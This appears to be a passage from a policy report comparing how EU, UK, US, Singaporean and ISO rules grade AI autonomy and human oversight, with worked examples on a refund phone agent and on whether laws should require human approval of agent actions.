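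The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that "AI agent" has no legal definition, but that the existing rules for AI systems and models cover agents. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

### Which duties apply now

The AI Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start a few days later.

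| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that generates child abuse material, or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 14 oversight, for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 oversight, for AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

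The only provision that ties oversight to the level of autonomy does not apply until December 2027. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates for the bans and the rules on high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that its AI Office can now enforce the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules for other companies' systems.

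At present, the most important duty for chatbot providers is to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty doesn't depend on autonomy. The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on it in July, and AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that they give agents and chatbots as examples. The phone agent therefore has to tell callers it is an AI, whether the refund is $5 or $500. The ban on harmful manipulation also applies to the companion chatbot regardless of its autonomy. Neither system is likely to count as high-risk, so Article 14 may never apply to them.

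### Decisions "solely" by machine

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, sets a single threshold for automation rather than a scale. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even when a decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

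An obvious way around the rule is to have a clerk approve the computer's decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it disclosed her score but not how it had weighted the data, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

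The court held that the score could itself be the decision. A German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan, so the score played a "determining role". The judges also worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain its reasoning, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

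After this judgment, putting a clerk between the score and the refusal protects a company less than before, because the test is how strongly the clerk relies on the score. The judgment doesn't specify how much reliance is too much. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court took the German court's description as given. If clerks followed the score in 80% of cases instead of nearly all, the answer would be less clear. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, so an inspector would have to look at cases where a careful clerk should have disagreed.

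The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text from the member states appeared to have dropped the change. Negotiations were still going on when the AI Omnibus took effect.

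### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulations describe what a reviewer has to do. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions, which means that a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. As Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* sets out, a reviewer counts as involved only if they:

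- know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis

The rules don't apply to a business whose reviewers meet these conditions. The National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception. The state agency, the CPPA, removed references to AI from the regulations, but they still apply to any technology that performs the function they cover, so a company can't avoid them by arguing that its software isn't AI.

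This is a better test than "solely", because a clerk who signs without looking fails the second condition. The test overlaps with Gaube and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, but it doesn't mention time. A trained reviewer with full authority who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A training certificate and a job description can prove the first and third conditions. The second is much harder to check, because a log normally shows that someone opened a file but not that they analysed it.

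### Self-driving under UK law

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if its makers intended a particular feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Assessors have to consider the location and circumstances, so a car may pass for motorways but fail for city centres.

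J3016 assigns a level based mainly on what the manufacturer designed a feature to do. The UK test also depends on whether the feature works, and the result has legal consequences. The "user-in-charge" is the person in position to take control while an authorised feature is driving. With some exceptions, they commit no offence through the way the car drives. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from a transport safety group, explains that the user-in-charge must still keep the car roadworthy and take over after a timed "transition demand". A separate company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for the vehicle while it drives itself.

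Some authorised features can handle a whole journey without a user-in-charge, and a licensed operator oversees the trip. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, the safety goal for features with or without a user-in-charge is to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

Here the nominal reviewer would be the driver. A manufacturer could avoid authorisation by stating that the driver must watch the road at all times, even if it knows that many drivers look at their phones instead. The driver would still be liable for a crash. To limit such avoidance, the Act makes it an offence to market driver assistance as self-driving, as Carrilho notes in a September 2026 summary. Most of the scheme still needs detailed regulations, which the government aims to complete in 2027.

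### Graded schemes

The international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), has a full scale. It describes seven levels in roughly these terms:

| Level | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | An operator fully controls the system |
| 1 | Assistance | The system assists an operator |
| 2 | Partial automation | Some functions run automatically while an outside agent stays in control |
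| 3 | Conditional automation | The system performs a specific task, and an outside agent is ready to take over |
| 4 | High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| 5 | Full automation | The system performs its whole mission without outside intervention |
| 6 | Autonomy | The system can also change its goals or its intended domain of use without outside oversight |

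The standard uses the word "autonomy" only for its top level. The mail agent would be at Level 5, because it handles the whole inbox alone but can't give itself a different job, so the standard would class it as automated rather than autonomous. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a system that works without any human involvement is "fully autonomous". A contract promising "no autonomous AI" would allow or forbid the mail agent depending on which document a judge consulted. The standard is a vocabulary, so it attaches no duties to its levels.

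Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is voluntary guidance. Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles on the subject in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* and knew of no other formal framework specifically for agentic AI. Singapore's framework describes agents as usually having "some degree of independent planning and action taking" over several steps. Much like the EU's wording, this sets a minimum level of independence but defines no higher levels. Because organisations choose their own limits and checkpoints, a bank and a shop could both follow the framework and end up with very different rules.

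A pilot in Utah shows how a graded rule can work in practice. In October 2026 the state began to let an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin, and the physician's role changes with the number of patients:

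| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a sample every week |

Anyone with the patient records can tell which step the pilot has reached and what the physician has to do. Under the classes in Utah's draft bill, the AI would stop being an assistive system after its hundredth patient, even if its software stayed the same.

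The number of patients measures experience, not safety. If one prescription in 200 contained a serious mistake and each patient received one prescription, the chance of at least one among the first 100 patients would be 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Among the first 500 it would be 92%. A clean record at the end of the first step would be weak evidence that serious mistakes are rare. The second step provides much better evidence, but in that step patients receive their prescriptions before anyone checks them.

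### Company thresholds

Developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would oblige them to strengthen their safeguards. The thresholds closest to autonomy concern AI research:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.
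- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It lists "long-range autonomy" only as an area for further research.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

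These thresholds concern capability, so a model can cross one while a person approves everything it does, and a model far below all three can run an inbox unattended. Measuring capability makes sense for the risks the companies have in mind, since anyone who stole the model could ignore every limit on its use. But the thresholds don't help a shop decide what its phone agent may do, and a regulator can't use them to limit permitted autonomy.

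Boddy and Joseph propose that regulators measure agency inside the model itself. Probes, which are simple programs trained to read a model's internal activity, would score independent operation and the other two parts of agency in their definition. Software could then raise or lower each score. Regulators could require tests before release, and insurers could charge more for agents with high scores. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the approach still needs testing. Even a reliable score would describe the model and not its permissions. For example, an owner could schedule a very cautious model to send email every hour.

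### Six requirements

The gaps in these rules suggest what a graded definition needs before a law or a safety rule can use it:

1. It has to state the unit it rates. The GDPR rates a decision and the UK Act a vehicle with a particular feature, while "level of autonomy" in Article 14 belongs to a whole system that may do many things.
2. Each level needs a criterion that an outsider can observe. Utah's patient count meets this requirement, but "commensurate" oversight doesn't.
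3. A named person or company has to be responsible at every level. The UK Act does this by dividing responsibility between the user-in-charge and the self-driving entity. Where the responsible person is supposed to review the work, they also need enough time and information to do it.
4. The level has to come with operating conditions. The Utah AI has permission to treat acne from a short list, and its record there says little about how it would treat asthma.
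5. Certain events have to trigger a new assessment, such as a new model, a new tool, edited instructions or a run of mistakes. Autonomy certificates would need renewal for similar reasons.
6. Every level has to carry its own duty. Without one, a level is only a description, as in the ISO standard.

A rule can be bad even if its definition meets all six, for example if it requires too little at a dangerous level. But if the definition fails one, a company and its regulator can disagree about what the rule requires without either being wrong.

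### Trying the requirements on the phone agent

Suppose a regulator wanted a graded rule for software that pays refunds. A first attempt might look like this:

| Step | What the agent may do | Who is responsible | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain the refund policy | Shop manager | Keep the policy up to date |
| 2 | Recommend a refund, which an employee decides on and pays | Employee | Record the reason for the decision |
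| 3 | Prepare a refund, which an employee releases | Employee | Open the order before releasing the money |
| 4 | Pay refunds up to a fixed limit | Shop manager | Check a sample every week and let callers reach a person |
| 5 | Pay any refund | Shop manager | Check every large refund within a day |

The phone agent is at step 4 for small refunds and at step 2 or 3 for larger ones, depending on how much it fills in for the staff. An assessor could tell which from the payment records. At step 4, the refund limit also limits the shop's losses. If the agent pays 400 small refunds a week and 2% are wrong, the shop loses at most $400.

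If the rule rates single payments, a caller who is owed $150 could get three refunds of $50 without any staff member seeing them. Rating the whole order prevents this, because the software can add up everything it has paid on that order. The rule also has to count refusals. An agent that wrongly turns down a $30 refund moves no money, so a limit on payments would never catch the error, although the caller may be legally entitled to the $30.

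At step 2, the agent could still promise a refund when it is only allowed to recommend one. The payment records would show that an employee made the decision, so an inspector would also have to sample call recordings.

The caller can't be the responsible person, because they have no access to payments and have an interest in the result. A careless definition could still count them as the human in the loop, so the rule should require someone at the shop to fill that role, with a named deputy for when that person is away.

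Software can check some operating conditions, such as the age of an order, but the agent may miss a call that falls outside the conditions, like the one about the kettle. The regulator could require the shop to test the agent on such calls before reaching step 4 and after every change of model. The rule would then depend on a test result that an inspector can check, rather than on the agent's unobserved judgement during each call.

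Finally, the shop needs a rule for reducing the agent's autonomy as well as increasing it. For example, if a weekly sample contained three wrong refunds, the agent could return to step 3 until the manager had found the cause. The manager might be tempted to check samples less carefully to avoid this, so someone else should occasionally recheck the same refunds.

### Whether the law should require approval

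At steps 2 and 3, nothing happens until an employee acts. Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to require this. In its view, requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Its main evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent. It also estimates that 80% of the tool calls it sampled came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

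Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells agents, and an agent that waits for approval does less work. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who want to keep people involved, also think that constant requests for approval wear reviewers out.

The evidence comes mostly from programming and is weakest in the fields where legislators would be most likely to require approval, such as medicine, law and finance. Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test, compare and review it before release. In those other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. A doctor can't check an agent's prescription by trying it on the patient, the way a programmer can check an agent's code by running tests.

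For some actions, monitoring can't replace approval. Once the mail agent has sent a message, its owner can't intervene, however closely they were watching. An approval rule limited to such actions might also add little work for reviewers. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, which implies about eight approvals per thousand tool calls instead of a thousand. With so few requests, each could include more of the context, as plans in Claude Code do.

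EU law already contains a rule like this. Article 14 normally requires that overseers be able to override a system, but not that they approve each output, which is close to what Anthropic recommends. It is stricter about systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate in policing, border control, migration or asylum. Legislators evidently thought a false match could do too much harm to rely on monitoring alone, though the exemption covers some of the cases where a false match would be most serious.

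The low 0.8% figure is an average over work that is nearly half programming, whereas almost everything the mail agent does is irreversible. An owner who had to approve every reply would hardly need the agent, so the rule would have to single out serious actions, such as replies that promise money or accept a contract. Ordinary software can easily recognise and hold payments, deletions and messages to strangers, but recognising a promise in a friendly email takes a model, which will sometimes miss one.

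A mandatory approval can also become a formality. A regulator could require a company to plant a few wrong requests among the real ones and report how many the reviewers caught. If the reviewers missed most, the company would have to give them more time or fewer cases.
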